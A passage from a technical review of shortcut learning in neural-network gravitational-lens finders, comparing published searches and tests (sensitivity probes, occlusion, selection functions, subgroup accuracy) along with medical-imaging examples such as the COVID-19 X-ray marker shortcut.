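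In their 2018 search, Jacobs and colleagues ran two kinds of network on the same catalogue. The networks trained only on simulated ellipticals, with and without lensed light, classified 98.6 percent of their validation images correctly. On the catalogue, they gave an average score above 0.5 to 156,776 of 1,061,868 objects (15 percent), although the team expected only about 110 detectable lenses in the whole survey at the distances it was searching. The networks trained with random catalogue objects as non-lenses gave such scores to 9,328. Some of the excess probably came from differences between simulated and real ellipticals, so unfamiliar shapes may not explain all of it.

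The networks trained with random objects also made errors. Jacobs and colleagues looked at 49 images selected only because these networks scored them above 0.999, and all 49 were false positives. They do not describe those images separately, so the images could show ellipticals or something else.

### What the false positives in a Euclid search looked like

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgileLens*, sorted a much larger collection of false positives. Their starting network, trained on 60,000 partly simulated images in one optical band, picked out 73,825 possible lenses from about 3.4 million objects in Euclid's first small data release. Forecasts predicted about 670 lenses that bright in the data, so roughly 99 percent of the selection had to be wrong. Ten experts voted on each of the 1,000 highest-scoring images, and the team kept 27 clear lenses.

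Most of the false positives belonged to four classes: ellipticals, spirals, edge-on spirals and diffraction spikes (straight rays that a telescope's optics produce around a bright star). Spirals were the most common. To sort the images, the team trained another network on about 100 hand-picked examples of each class. It was right 90 percent of the time, which was enough to collect visibly different groups of non-lenses for training.

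The ellipticals in this list look like the foreground galaxy in a lens. Spiral arms can look like lensed arcs, and so can an edge-on disc or a diffraction spike, since each is a thin streak of light that may lie close to another galaxy. The starting network therefore mistook both kinds of object for lenses, those that resemble the foreground galaxy and those that resemble the arcs.

The high number of spirals among the false positives does not show that they were the network's main weakness, because the number of false positives in a subgroup depends on $q_k$ as well as $f_k$, and spirals are common. Suppose 60 percent of non-lenses are spirals and a network flags 2 percent of them, while 5 percent are ellipticals and it flags 10 percent of those. Spiral false positives then make up 1.2 percent of all non-lenses and elliptical ones 0.5 percent. Spirals are more than twice as common among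 the false positives, although the network is five times as likely to flag an elliptical. Xu and colleagues do not report how many objects of each class were in the catalogue, so the false-positive rate for each class cannot be calculated from their results.

The team then trained a different network on the real lenses and a balanced sample of these false positives. They retrained it as they found more of both, for three rounds in all. Experts classed 441 of the final version's 4,000 highest-ranked objects as sure or probable lenses, 464 as possible lenses and 3,095 as non-lenses. The false positives still included spirals (particularly barred ones), diffraction spikes, galaxies with close companions and isolated red ellipticals.

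Xu and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to structural resemblance, since a barred spiral, for example, can have a bright centre surrounded by something like a ring. This explanation is less convincing for an isolated elliptical, whose only obvious resemblance to a lens is that it looks like the foreground galaxy. The final network may therefore still rely partly on that galaxy, even though its training set included ellipticals as non-lenses from the start. But it cannot rely on the galaxy alone, because 427 of its 1,000 highest-ranked images showed known lens candidates.

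The mix of false positives also changes with the catalogue. In the 2018 search by Jacobs and colleagues, only about 5 percent of false positives were spiral arms and similar imitations. Another 10 percent were blue objects near red ones, 25 percent were too faint to judge, and 60 percent were irregular objects with no clear source of confusion. The team had restricted the search to very red objects, which excluded many spirals before the networks scored any candidates.

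### Three lens finders on the same galaxies

Comparing networks trained with different non-lenses should show whether the choice of non-lenses matters on real images. In *Does Machine Learning Work?*, González, Collett and colleagues (2025) compared three lens finders on about 750,000 Dark Energy Survey objects that all three had scored. The finders came from searches by Jacobs and colleagues in 2019, Rojas and colleagues in 2022, and González and colleagues in 2025.

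Seven experts regraded 1,651 published lens candidates from this set. They judged 61 to be definite lenses, 217 probable and 1,208 unlikely. The researchers set aside 12 of the definite lenses for a test and lowered each network's threshold until the network found at least eight of them.

| Search | Non-lenses used in training | Test lenses found | Images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
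| Jacobs and colleagues | Random catalogue objects | 8 of 12 | 86,021 | 0.01% |
| Rojas and colleagues | Luminous red galaxies | 8 of 12 | 19,139 | 0.04% |
| González and colleagues | Red spheroids and seven other classes, mostly common impostors | 10 of 12 | 426 | 2.35% |

These precisions are underestimates, because the flagged images come from all 750,000 objects but the lenses come only from the one-fifth of inspected candidates that the researchers had set aside. This affects all three networks, so it does not explain the differences between them.

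The subgroup argument predicts this order. Every object in the comparison had passed the colour cuts of the two earlier searches, which together favour red galaxies. A network that had learned to recognise red galaxies by training against random non-lenses would flag many of these objects, while one trained against both unlensed ellipticals and common impostors should flag far fewer.

However, the searches differed in almost everything else. Their networks had different designs, with about 9 million, 4 million and 86 million weights. The largest had been pretrained on millions of ordinary photographs, and its designers made the sources in their simulated lenses about six times brighter than in reality. The 2025 search also used deeper images. González and colleagues conclude that they cannot identify exactly why the searches' performance differed.

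*Euclid* (2024), a smaller test on Euclid images of the Perseus cluster, provides somewhat cleaner evidence because it compared networks that shared a design but were trained differently. Their performance differed, and the researchers concluded that the training sample plays a crucial role. Even the best network produced about nine false positives for every true positive. The test did not vary the non-lenses alone, so it cannot show how much the galaxy cue contributed.

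González and colleagues also compared the 5,000 highest-ranked objects from each network, and the two most similar lists shared fewer than 600 objects. Most of the objects on each list must be non-lenses, since the experts found only 278 definite or probable lenses among the known candidates. The networks therefore make largely different mistakes, and a network that rejects one network's false positives may still accept another's. The best way of combining the three networks' scores flagged only 69 images and still found nine of the 12 test lenses.

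### When a flagged elliptical is not evidence of a shortcut

An apparent false positive among ellipticals may have a cause other than the shortcut. The object could be an unconfirmed lens, or the image could be so ambiguous that a good classifier would flag it too.

An elliptical with no visible arc in a survey image could still be an unconfirmed lens. *The DESI Single Fiber Lens Search. I* (2025) lists more than 4,000 candidates found from spectra instead of images. It predicts that 2,142 of them are real lenses that sharper images should confirm, and none has archival Hubble images.

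People also reject real lenses. *Gravitational Lenses in UNIONS and Euclid (GLUE) I* (2025) compares a ground-based search with Euclid images of the same area. It estimates that Euclid could confirm as lenses about 600 (6.7 percent) of the systems classified as non-lenses in the ground-based search, with an uncertainty of more than half that number. Volunteers in the earlier Euclid search had also rejected two of the lenses that Xu and colleagues graded A.

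Accepted candidates are ambiguous too. Lines and colleagues describe the grades in the latest Euclid catalogue as "imperfect in both directions". Xu and colleagues compared their experts' grades with those from the earlier search and found that 116 lenses had received a lower grade and 136 a higher one. Of the 78 candidates in *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine B*, spectra confirmed six and helped to rule out one. The researchers tried to model the lensing in 53 candidates, and the models supported 38, ruled out six and failed for nine. *Mass-to-light ratio of elliptical galaxies* (2026) discards several Euclid candidates because their rings have the irregular structure of ring galaxies, and others because the model predicts a counter-image that does not appear.

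A network without the shortcut would also flag some ellipticals wrongly. In the earlier example of a faint smudge, the chance of a lens was about 40 percent beside a massive galaxy and 4 percent beside a random object. With a threshold of 30 percent, a calibrated network would flag the smudge only beside the massive galaxy, and about 60 percent of those flags would be wrong. Its false positives would be concentrated among massive galaxies because it correctly treats a massive galaxy as evidence for a lens.

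Even a list with many flagged ellipticals is therefore weak evidence. But even if 10 percent of rejected objects turned out to be lenses, near the top of the range in the ground-based comparison, the other 90 percent would still be errors. In the survey example, the galaxy rule flags about 50,000 ellipticals for 100 lenses. If there were ten times as many lenses, about 49,000 of the flagged ellipticals would still be mistakes.

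Ambiguity can explain high scores only for images that contain something that could be mistaken for lensing. The galaxy rule gives a high score to every elliptical, including those that show no trace of an arc in sharp, deep images. A high false positive rate among these clean ellipticals is much harder to explain without a shortcut, so a test for the galaxy shortcut should measure that rate.

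## What tests of working lens finders have found

Few published tests measure how often a lens finder flags elliptical galaxies that show no lensing. Most use images of lenses and measure how the score varies with some property. These tests can show whether a network uses the arcs and which lenses it finds most easily, but they give less evidence about whether the foreground galaxy alone can produce a high score.

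### The sensitivity probe

Jacobs and colleagues published the most detailed early test, which covers two networks from their Dark Energy Survey searches. The non-lenses in network A's training set were elliptical galaxies without arcs, while those in network B's were random survey objects. Each network had ten convolutional layers and more than 12 million weights.

The researchers called their method a sensitivity probe. They left each network unchanged and gave it groups of a few hundred images that differed in one property, such as the brightness of the source. For other properties, they altered the same images by increasing amounts, for example by adding noise. At each step they calculated the mean and spread of the score for the correct label, which is the lens score for a lens and one minus that score for a non-lens.

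The networks were tested on 5,000 simulated lenses, 5,000 unlensed ellipticals, 5,000 real objects of all types, and 500 known lenses or strong candidates. None of these images had been used in training.

### Hiding rings and discs

In one test, the researchers set the pixels in a ring around the centre of the image to zero and varied the ring's radius. Hiding the ring from 1.3 to 2.1 arcseconds lowered the mean score for lenses the most, to about 0.75. This ring is three pixels wide, as stated in the paper's conclusion, although the method section gives the width as five. Hiding a ring did not change the scores of non-lenses.

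Arcs in this survey typically lie at those radii, so the drop is good evidence that both networks used the arcs. The ring also hides some of the galaxy's outer light, but it leaves the bright centre visible. False positives in related searches also suggest that networks use arcs. In their 2018 paper, Jacobs and colleagues report that blue regions in spiral arms can strongly trigger a network's response to arcs.

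A simple explanation for the remaining score of 0.75 is that a ring 0.8 arcseconds wide leaves many arcs partly visible, since the lenses came in many sizes and the survey's images blur every point of light over about an arcsecond. The networks might instead have been recognising the elliptical, but the paper describes this result for both networks together, and network A had ellipticals in both of its training classes.

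The researchers also hid a disc at the centre of each image. Network A's mean lens score fell from 0.85 when the disc's radius was 0.9 arcseconds to 0.12 when it was 2 arcseconds. Network A rejected most lenses once the radius reached 1.5 arcseconds, and network B did so at just over 1 arcsecond.

A disc of 2 arcseconds hides the galaxy's centre and most of the arcs, so we cannot tell from that test which of them mattered. The smaller discs are a little more informative. Network A still recognised most lenses without the inner 0.9 arcseconds, so it did not need the galaxy's bright core. Network B declined faster, as we would expect if it relied more on the galaxy, because a growing disc covers the core first. But network B had also trained on many more kinds of non-lens, and it may have been more likely to reject an unfamiliar image with a hole in the middle.

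### Colour, sharpness, noise and brightness

To test sensitivity to colour, the researchers multiplied the brightness in each colour band by a separate random factor. The average lens score stayed above 0.9 until the typical change exceeded 20 percent, then fell quickly. When the typical change was about 50 percent, accuracy on an equal mix of lenses and non-lenses had dropped from nearly 100 percent to about 75 percent. This test altered the galaxy and the arcs together, so it shows only that colour mattered. The colour cuts that Jacobs and colleagues made for their 2019 search could also remove an unusually coloured lens before any network scored it.

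Another test was meant to study image quality but also helps separate the arcs from the foreground galaxy as cues. In one set of simulations, the researchers used real, unaltered foreground galaxies and changed the point spread function (PSF) of the arcs. The PSF is the small blurred patch that a telescope makes of a point of light. Lens scores fell when the arcs were either blurrier or sharper than those in training. A network that used only the galaxy would not have responded to these changes. Blurrier arcs affected network B much more than network A, so network B must have been using the arcs.

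The training simulations had a PSF of about 1 arcsecond, while the images in the 2019 search were sharper, at about 0.8. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the search may well have missed several lenses as a result.

Blurring the whole image lowered both networks' lens scores, as expected. More surprisingly, the blurrier an unlensed elliptical became, the more likely network A was to call it a lens, while network B became uncertain about non-lenses, with scores staying near 0.5. The researchers infer that network A was sensitive to the exact light profile of the ellipticals in its training set. It seems to have learned, in part, what an unlensed elliptical looks like and to have treated departures from that as lensing. A network can therefore give high scores to ellipticals without arcs even when the presence of an elliptical never predicted the label in training.

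As noise increased, network A's scores for both lenses and non-lenses moved close to 0.5, indicating uncertainty, while network B classified both as non-lenses with high confidence. The two-cue example suggests this is because an image with neither an elliptical nor an arc is almost certainly a non-lens in set B, while set A contains no such images. Noise hides both the galaxy and the arcs, so network B's response could reflect reliance on either. That response is more useful in a search because most noisy objects are not lenses.

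Larger magnitudes mean fainter objects. Network A's lens scores fell for sources fainter than about magnitude 21.5 and for foreground galaxies brighter than magnitude 19. Scores probably fell for bright galaxies because their light overwhelms the arcs. *Identification of gravitational lenses obscured by foreground light in the KiDS dataset* (2026) tries to solve this problem by subtracting the galaxy's light before classification.

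Network B performed well on bright foreground galaxies, but its lens scores fell quickly when the galaxy was fainter than about magnitude 21, while network A's did not fall until about 22.5. This would also be consistent with network B giving more weight to the galaxy. However, fainter galaxies tend to be less massive or more distant, so their arcs may also have been smaller or fainter. The researchers varied one property at a time and did not analyse how the properties were correlated.

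They repeated the noise, blur and colour tests on 116 images of real lens candidates. The results were broadly similar, with much more scatter.

### The missing score for unlensed ellipticals

Network B's score on unlensed ellipticals would be the decisive test of the galaxy shortcut. The test set included 5,000 of these galaxies, but the paper describes network A's results on ellipticals and network B's on random survey objects, and never gives network B's score on ellipticals alone.

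The random objects include some ellipticals, but if these were only 5 percent of the total, network B could give every elliptical a lens score of 1 and still average 0.95 for the correct label across all the random objects.

Network B's response to arcs also leaves the question open. In the two-cue example, the best classifier for set B likewise gives an elliptical a lower score without an arc, yet still flags it at a threshold of 0.5. The tests show that network B did not ignore lensing, but an elliptical alone may still have been enough for it to flag an image.

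### Finding the parts of the image that matter

In *Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning*, Wilde, Serjeant and colleagues (2022) trained two main networks, OU-66 and OU-200, on simulated Euclid images. To try to find which parts of each test image the networks relied on, they moved a small blank square across the image and recorded the lens score at every position.

In lenses that the networks recognised, covering the arcs or rings tended to lower the score. In images that the networks confidently rejected, covering the centre usually raised the score, whereas the galaxy rule predicts that hiding the galaxy would lower it. Covering spiral arms also raised the score, so the networks did not treat every curve as an arc. A heat-map method, which marks the pixels that contribute most to a score, highlighted the lensing signal in most examples.

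The researchers also altered images step by step to increase the lens score, which made the rings brighter, bluer and more complete. With OU-66, this process often added red and yellow light inside the ring as well, and when it started from random noise, it produced a blue ring around a red centre. OU-66 had apparently learned to associate the foreground galaxy with lensing, but in combination with a ring, which is closer to the intended rule than to the shortcut.

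However, at a threshold of 0.5, both networks missed most of the lenses in the final test. OU-66 found 22 percent and OU-200 found 44 percent. The maps also cover only selected examples, so they do not measure how often a network used the arcs.

During development, Wilde and colleagues found a shortcut that had nothing to do with the foreground galaxy. Their training set had too few non-lenses, so they added rotated and flipped copies of them, and accuracy rose above 90 percent. But Euclid's PSF has a roughly three-fold symmetry, so rotating an image changes the PSF's orientation. The network had learned to use this difference, which people could not see, to label unaltered images as lenses and altered ones as non-lenses. The researchers dropped the copies and corrected the imbalance by reweighting the two classes in the loss.

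A more drastic approach removes most of the galaxy's light before training. *HOLISMOKES -- XI. Evaluation of supervised neural networks for strong-lens searches* describes networks trained on the difference between a blue and a red image, in which a red galaxy largely disappears and blue arcs remain. These networks classified poorly, which may mean that lens finders need the galaxy's light, perhaps to judge whether an arc curves around something. But the researchers also point to light left over because the two images differ in sharpness, and the test does not distinguish between these explanations.

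### Which lenses networks find most easily

Later studies have concentrated on selection functions. The chance that a lens ends up in a catalogue is the product of two probabilities:

$$P_{\text{sel}} = P_{\text{det}} \times P_{\text{find}} .$$

$P_{\text{det}}$ is the chance that lensing produces distinct images in the survey data, and $P_{\text{find}}$ is the chance that the search recognises them. In *Selection functions of strong lens finding neural networks*, Herle, O’Riordan and Vegetti (2023) measured how $P_{\text{find}}$ depends on the properties of the lens.

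The researchers trained three networks of the same design, each on a million simulated images in a single band. The first set had smooth, simple foreground galaxies. The second had realistic ones, some with spiral arms or bright clumps. The third had quasars (very bright, point-like galactic centres) as sources, and unrelated galaxies nearby. They then raised the threshold in steps and compared the lenses that remained with the full test population.

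All three networks were more likely to detect lenses with large Einstein radii, and this was their strongest bias. Herle and colleagues explain that arcs farther from the galaxy's light are easier to separate from it. In the set with realistic galaxies, the median radius was 0.84 arcseconds for all lenses, 0.88 for those above a threshold the researchers call 8σ, and 1.04 for those above 12σ. That network was also more likely to detect lenses whose sources were larger and had more concentrated light.

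In the quasar set, raising the threshold did not favour lenses whose foreground galaxies were brighter or fainter relative to the source. Herle and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to distinguish the galaxy's light from the source's. But the comparison includes only lenses, so a network that raised its score equally for every foreground galaxy, bright or faint, would have given the same result.

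The thresholds were also extreme, since a score at 8σ differs from 1 by only about one part in a million billion. The researchers expect other networks to show the same kinds of bias, but at different thresholds.

For searches of real images, astronomers more often estimate the overall share of lenses found. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). Mass-to-light ratio of elliptical galaxies* (2026) estimates that the networks in Euclid's first search kept about 83 percent of lenses, and that about 64 percent passed both the networks and the human stages. These totals do not show which lenses were missed. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AgileLens* describes a plan to test which lenses its own network misses by adding simulated arcs to real galaxy images across the whole range of lens properties.

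### A low error rate on unlensed ellipticals

One recent study does report how often a network flags unlensed ellipticals. In *LUMA*, Donatiello, Nucita and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on luminous red galaxies from the Kilo-Degree Survey, half of them with simulated arcs added. As in set A, the galaxy could not predict the label. On test images, the network found 5,537 of 5,974 lenses. It flagged 139 of 6,026 unlensed galaxies, or 2.3 percent, so the galaxy alone was clearly not enough to trigger a detection.

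That rate depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the images. When they smoothed noise with a mean filter instead of a median filter and retrained the network, it flagged about 18 percent of the unlensed galaxies as lenses. They think the mean filter turned faint background fluctuations into arc-like shapes. If so, the network misclassified those ellipticals because of the false arcs, not because of the galaxies themselves.

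The network also recovered 263 of 267 real lens candidates from the same survey. This result provides little evidence about the shortcut, because the test included no real non-lenses. A network that flagged every image would have found all 267.

Donatiello and colleagues then examined the simulated lenses that LUMA missed. They trained several simpler models to predict, from properties such as Einstein radius and ellipticity, whether LUMA would classify a lens correctly. They conclude that LUMA's errors cluster among lenses with small Einstein radii, low ellipticity and poor alignment between source and deflector.

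It is physically plausible that small arcs are harder to find, but this analysis adds little support. The best of the simpler models was 75 percent accurate and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.86. The researchers describe the two outcomes as balanced, but those figures are compatible only if one outcome was much more common and the model was hardly ever right about the other. Always predicting the common outcome would have been about as accurate, or more so.

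### Five networks on the same Euclid images

Vincken and colleagues compared the five networks from the 2026 Euclid search on the 50 square degrees used for calibration. This area contained 627 grade A and B lenses, counting some systems more than once. The networks had access to the same pool of training images but ranked these lenses in quite different orders. Rank correlations for the ten pairs of networks ranged from 0.21 to 0.61, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

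As a result, the networks found more lenses together than any one of them did alone. Each network's 2,000 highest-ranked objects included between 153 and 422 of the lenses, while the five lists combined included 569. Taking the top 10,000 objects from each network raised the combined total to 623.

The researchers then compared how the networks ranked lenses with different properties across the whole survey. The table lists the main kinds of lens that the networks ranked higher, along with the calibration results for the top 2,000.

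| Network | Lenses in top 2,000 | Lenses in no other network's top 2,000 | Einstein radius | Brightness of foreground galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN1 (transformer) | 399 | 46 | Prefers large | Little preference |
| NN2 (eight convolutional networks averaged) | 217 | 18 | Ranks fall beyond 1.5–2 arcseconds | Prefers intermediate |
| NN3 (four convolutional layers) | 153 | 8 | Ranks fall beyond 1.5–2 arcseconds | Prefers intermediate |
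| NN4 (first trained to describe galaxy shapes) | 272 | 30 | Ranks fall beyond 1.5–2 arcseconds | Prefers faint |
| NN5 (as NN4, plus near-infrared images) | 422 | 51 | Prefers large | Prefers bright |

All five networks ranked lenses lower when the foreground galaxy had a Sérsic index below about 2. The index measures how concentrated a galaxy's light is, and is usually low for disc galaxies and high for ellipticals. Vincken and colleagues suggest that the networks acquired this bias from simulated lenses built on luminous red galaxies. Combining more networks would not correct the bias if they all shared it.

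We would expect this if the networks treated an elliptical galaxy as evidence for lensing, but there are other possible reasons. Arcs are harder to see against a disc's own structure, and the sample contained relatively few disc lenses.

The comparison also covers only the 7,963 lenses that the researchers could model, slightly more than half of the grade A and B catalogue. Human inspectors had already selected these lenses, and Lines and colleagues found that inspectors were more likely to recognise lenses with larger Einstein radii when the arcs stood out equally well from the noise. Lenses that both the networks and the inspectors tend to miss would rarely appear in the comparison.

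### Why the results on Einstein radius differ

These studies seem to disagree about Einstein radius. Jacobs and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to the score, while Herle and colleagues found that it mattered more than anything else. Two of the Euclid networks rank large lenses higher, and the other three rank them lower.

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of lenses tested. Jacobs and colleagues used simulated lenses with radii from 1.0 to 2.7 arcseconds, which they chose as typical of detectable lenses in their survey. This range leaves out the small lenses that a network would be most likely to miss. The other simulations and the Euclid catalogue include many lenses below 1 arcsecond, where the arcs begin to merge with the galaxy's light. Which lenses count as small also depends on the survey. LUMA's simulated lenses had radii of at least 1.4 arcseconds, which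 would be large for Euclid.

The measurements also differed. Suppose a network's final total $z$ is 10 for a small lens and 40 for a large one. Both scores round to 1.000, so a mean score like the one in the sensitivity probe would show no difference. A ranking of millions of objects, or an extreme threshold like those of Herle and colleagues, would strongly favour the large lens.

Training data may explain the decline for the largest lenses. Jacobs and colleagues found that network B's scores fell slightly for radii above 1.75 arcseconds. They point out that its training lenses were mostly small, while the spirals among its non-lenses could be any size, so a large curve was more likely to be a spiral arm than a lensed arc. In the largest set of Euclid simulations, the maximum radius was 2 arcseconds, close to where three of the networks begin to rank lenses lower. The transformer is an exception,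 perhaps because it was trained on images cropped towards the corners, which may have taught it to recognise large and off-centre arcs.

Most of these results could fit a pattern in which scores rise with Einstein radius as the arcs emerge from the galaxy's light, level off, and then fall when the arcs become larger than those in the training set. Nobody has yet tested one network over that whole range with the other properties held fixed.

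### Preferring certain lenses or relying on the galaxy

A selection function describes how a network treats lenses, whereas the galaxy shortcut is about how it treats ellipticals that are not lenses. Two networks can have the same preferences among lenses and differ completely on the shortcut, as in this invented example:

| | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Finds lenses with a bright foreground galaxy | 90% | 90% |
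| Finds lenses with a faint foreground galaxy | 60% | 60% |
| Flags bright ellipticals without arcs | 0.1% | 40% |

Network X might be more likely to classify bright galaxies as lenses because they tend to be massive and produce wide arcs. Network Y often classifies an image as a lens based on the galaxy instead of the arcs. Measurements made only on lenses could not distinguish the two networks.

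A network that finds lenses of every Einstein radius equally well may not be recognising the lensing either. It could get the same result by flagging every large elliptical galaxy, provided all the lenses had one in the foreground.

Among the Euclid networks, NN5 most resembles network Y. It ranks lenses with bright foreground galaxies highly, and many of the false positives that only NN5 placed in its top 2,000 are smooth, bright ellipticals. Vincken and colleagues suggest that it may also use information from the foreground galaxy. The false positives are better evidence for this than the highly ranked lenses, because they contain no lensing.

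NN5 cannot be relying on the foreground galaxy alone. The 2,000 objects it ranked highest in the calibration area included 422 lenses, while 2,000 massive galaxies chosen at random would include about 13. NN5 also had the highest AUC of the five finders, at 0.99, so using the foreground galaxy may help it more than it hurts.

Vincken and colleagues say that NN5's image processing, which increases contrast and picks out edges, could make the structure of foreground galaxies more prominent. They say this needs further testing, and that heat maps could help show whether a network responds mainly to the foreground galaxy or to the lensing features. Their paper shows examples of NN5's false positives but does not report what share of all bright, unlensed ellipticals NN5 ranked so highly. Without that figure, it is unclear whether NN5 resembles network Y or makes only a few conspicuous mistakes.

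## Testing for a suspected shortcut

Researchers who suspect that a network such as NN5 relies on the foreground galaxy already know which cue to test. They can sort test images by whether the cue is present, test the network on images from another source, or edit images to remove or add the cue. Editing takes more work but gives better evidence about what causes a score.

### Accuracy by subgroup

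The easiest test is to measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue. For a lens finder and the galaxy cue, there are four subgroups: lenses with and without a foreground elliptical, and non-lenses with and without one. The lowest accuracy among them is called the worst-subgroup accuracy. A network that uses the galaxy shortcut should do badly on non-lenses with an elliptical and on lenses whose foreground galaxy is a disc.

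A classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the worst subgroup. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on different 10 percent subsets of a standard set of bird photographs. In the full training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear against water and 95 percent of landbirds against land. Some of the classifiers had similar average accuracy but very different worst-subgroup accuracy.

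The subgroups that matter most are often tiny. Delzer and Bender trained a network to detect breast cancer in 800 tissue images from two hospitals, chosen so that the hospital matched the diagnosis 98 percent of the time. The network classified 198 of 200 validation images correctly. The two rare subgroups had only two validation images each, and the network got both right in one subgroup and both wrong in the other, so its worst-subgroup accuracy was zero.

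The second result was weak evidence, because two correct answers out of two are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true accuracy as low as 22 percent. On a balanced test of 6,800 images, the network's accuracy was 9 percent on its worst subgroup and averaged 71 percent on the other three. Testing on the training images would not have revealed this failure, because the network classified all of them correctly, including the eight in each rare subgroup.

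Some lens searches have sorted their errors in a similar way. *Searching for galaxy-scale strong-lenses in galaxy clusters with deep networks* (2023) breaks down false positives by the galaxy's brightness and colour. Some were blue disc galaxies, which were rare in the training set. For bright galaxies, the researchers suggest that some training lenses had arcs that were lost in the galaxy's glare, which would have taught the networks to predict hidden lensing from a bright galaxy alone. Lenses without a visible arc had the same effect in the two-cue example.

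This explanation is plausible, but sorting the errors cannot confirm it. Bright galaxies differ from faint ones in many ways, including how many neighbours they have, and any of these differences could raise the score.

### Images from another source

A network that performs worse on images from a new hospital or survey may have relied on a cue that does not carry over, as the pneumonia classifier did. But the instruments, population and labelling may all change at once, so the drop in performance does not identify the cue.

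A network that does equally well on the new images may still use a shortcut, if the shortcut works there too. This is a particular problem for lens finders. Recognising the foreground galaxy would be enough to find most lenses in any survey, so only tests on unlensed ellipticals could reveal the shortcut.

### Covering part of the image

Researchers have already shown by occlusion, which covers part of the image, that several lens finders use the arcs. To test for the galaxy shortcut, a researcher can cover the arcs completely and count how many lenses the network still flags. If it flags most of them, something else in the image is enough for it to flag a lens, and the foreground galaxy is the obvious candidate.

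The covering can also affect the score. Researchers often set the covered pixels to zero, but the brightness that zero represents depends on how the image was prepared. In their 2019 search, Jacobs and colleagues rescaled the images to a mean of zero, so pixels set to zero after that step would have average brightness, brighter than the sky and darker than the galaxy's centre. A ring of such pixels around a galaxy might look like an arc or a gap.

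Filling the gap with pixels from the opposite side of the galaxy is less conspicuous. An elliptical looks much the same when rotated by 180 degrees, so the result resembles an unlensed one if there is no counter-image on that side. Covering an equal area elsewhere in the image helps show how much of the change comes from the editing.

### Pairs that differ in one cue

The best evidence comes from comparing the classifier's scores on two images that are identical except for one cue. Simulating lenses by adding arcs to real galaxy images produces such pairs with little extra work, because the original image shows the same galaxy without arcs. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the added light, and the original image's score shows whether an elliptical galaxy alone is enough to trigger a detection.

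The network must not have seen either version of the galaxy in training. This is easy to get wrong when simulators reuse each galaxy several times. Vincken and colleagues therefore searched automatically for near-copies shared between their training and validation images when they trained AstroVink, and removed four.

### Chest X-rays in the first year of COVID-19

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) combined several of these tests to investigate whether networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned to recognise the disease. Many teams had reported accurate networks during 2020, but they had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly.

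Teams usually published instructions for building their networks but not the trained networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers therefore designed a representative network and audited hundreds of variants of it. According to the study's 2020 preprint, the positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negatives from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital.

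The networks did well on new images from these two collections, but their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from the same region. Those networks, too, did well on their own collection and badly on the other.

The researchers then tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so it was not a result of the network's size. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some images labelled positive might have shown no signs of disease. But the drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

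To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows, and the letters technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. The generators altered the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but often altered the markers and borders as well. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class.

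Those images changed several cues at once, so the researchers edited the markers separately, swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image (13.85 in log odds) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image (5.63 in log odds).

Swapping 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size served as a control. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. So the marker's content mattered, not just the disturbance of pasting something in. In another test, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image raised its odds about 700-fold. Because these figures come from single images, they show that a marker can change the answer but not how often it does.

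DeGrave and colleagues also warn that the performance the networks retained in Spain may depend partly on shortcuts. The patients' position in the image differed between positives and negatives in both collections. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, and sex would predict the label wherever more men than women had the disease. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They inferred this from the size of the drop and the existence of shortcuts that also work at new hospitals, but did not measure the share directly.

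### Generated counterfactual images

Many cues are harder to cut out and paste than a marker. Counterfactual images can be used to test for these cues. A counterfactual image is a realistic version of a picture, changed just enough to reverse the classifier's answer. If the change affects only something irrelevant to the correct label, the classifier has a shortcut.

Recent studies make these counterfactual images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes trials on classifiers with planted shortcuts, such as the brightness of the background or the hospital that supplied a tissue sample. Because the researchers had planted the shortcuts, they knew which change a good counterfactual should show.

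Delzer and Bender (2026) applied a method of this kind to several classifiers, including one that separated smiling from unsmiling faces. In its training set, a watermark was usually bolder on the smiling faces. One counterfactual gave an unsmiling person a smile. Another left the mouth unchanged but made the watermark bolder, and the classifier changed its answer to "smiling".

The researchers generated four counterfactuals for each image. A second network, trained on balanced data, stood in for a human expert and judged whether the correct label had changed. The share in which it had changed measures how well the classifier's rule agrees with the expert's.

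There is some evidence that the method found real faults. After the researchers expanded the training data with the images whose correct label had not changed, average accuracy across subgroups rose from 51 to 94.5 percent for a classifier that had been using background brightness, but stayed at 75.4 percent for one version of the hospital data.

The same method could start with an unlensed elliptical and raise its lens score. If the generator added arcs, the network would be responding to lensing, but if it only made the galaxy larger and brighter, that would suggest the shortcut. However, a generator trained on the same biased images may have learned to change the galaxy and the arcs together. Simulated pairs avoid this problem because the researchers decide exactly what changes.

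### A four-cell test for a lens finder

When Jacobs and colleagues published their sensitivity probe, they suggested grouping test images by two properties at once. The smallest version has four groups: elliptical galaxies with an arc, elliptical galaxies without one, other galaxies with an arc, and other galaxies without one.

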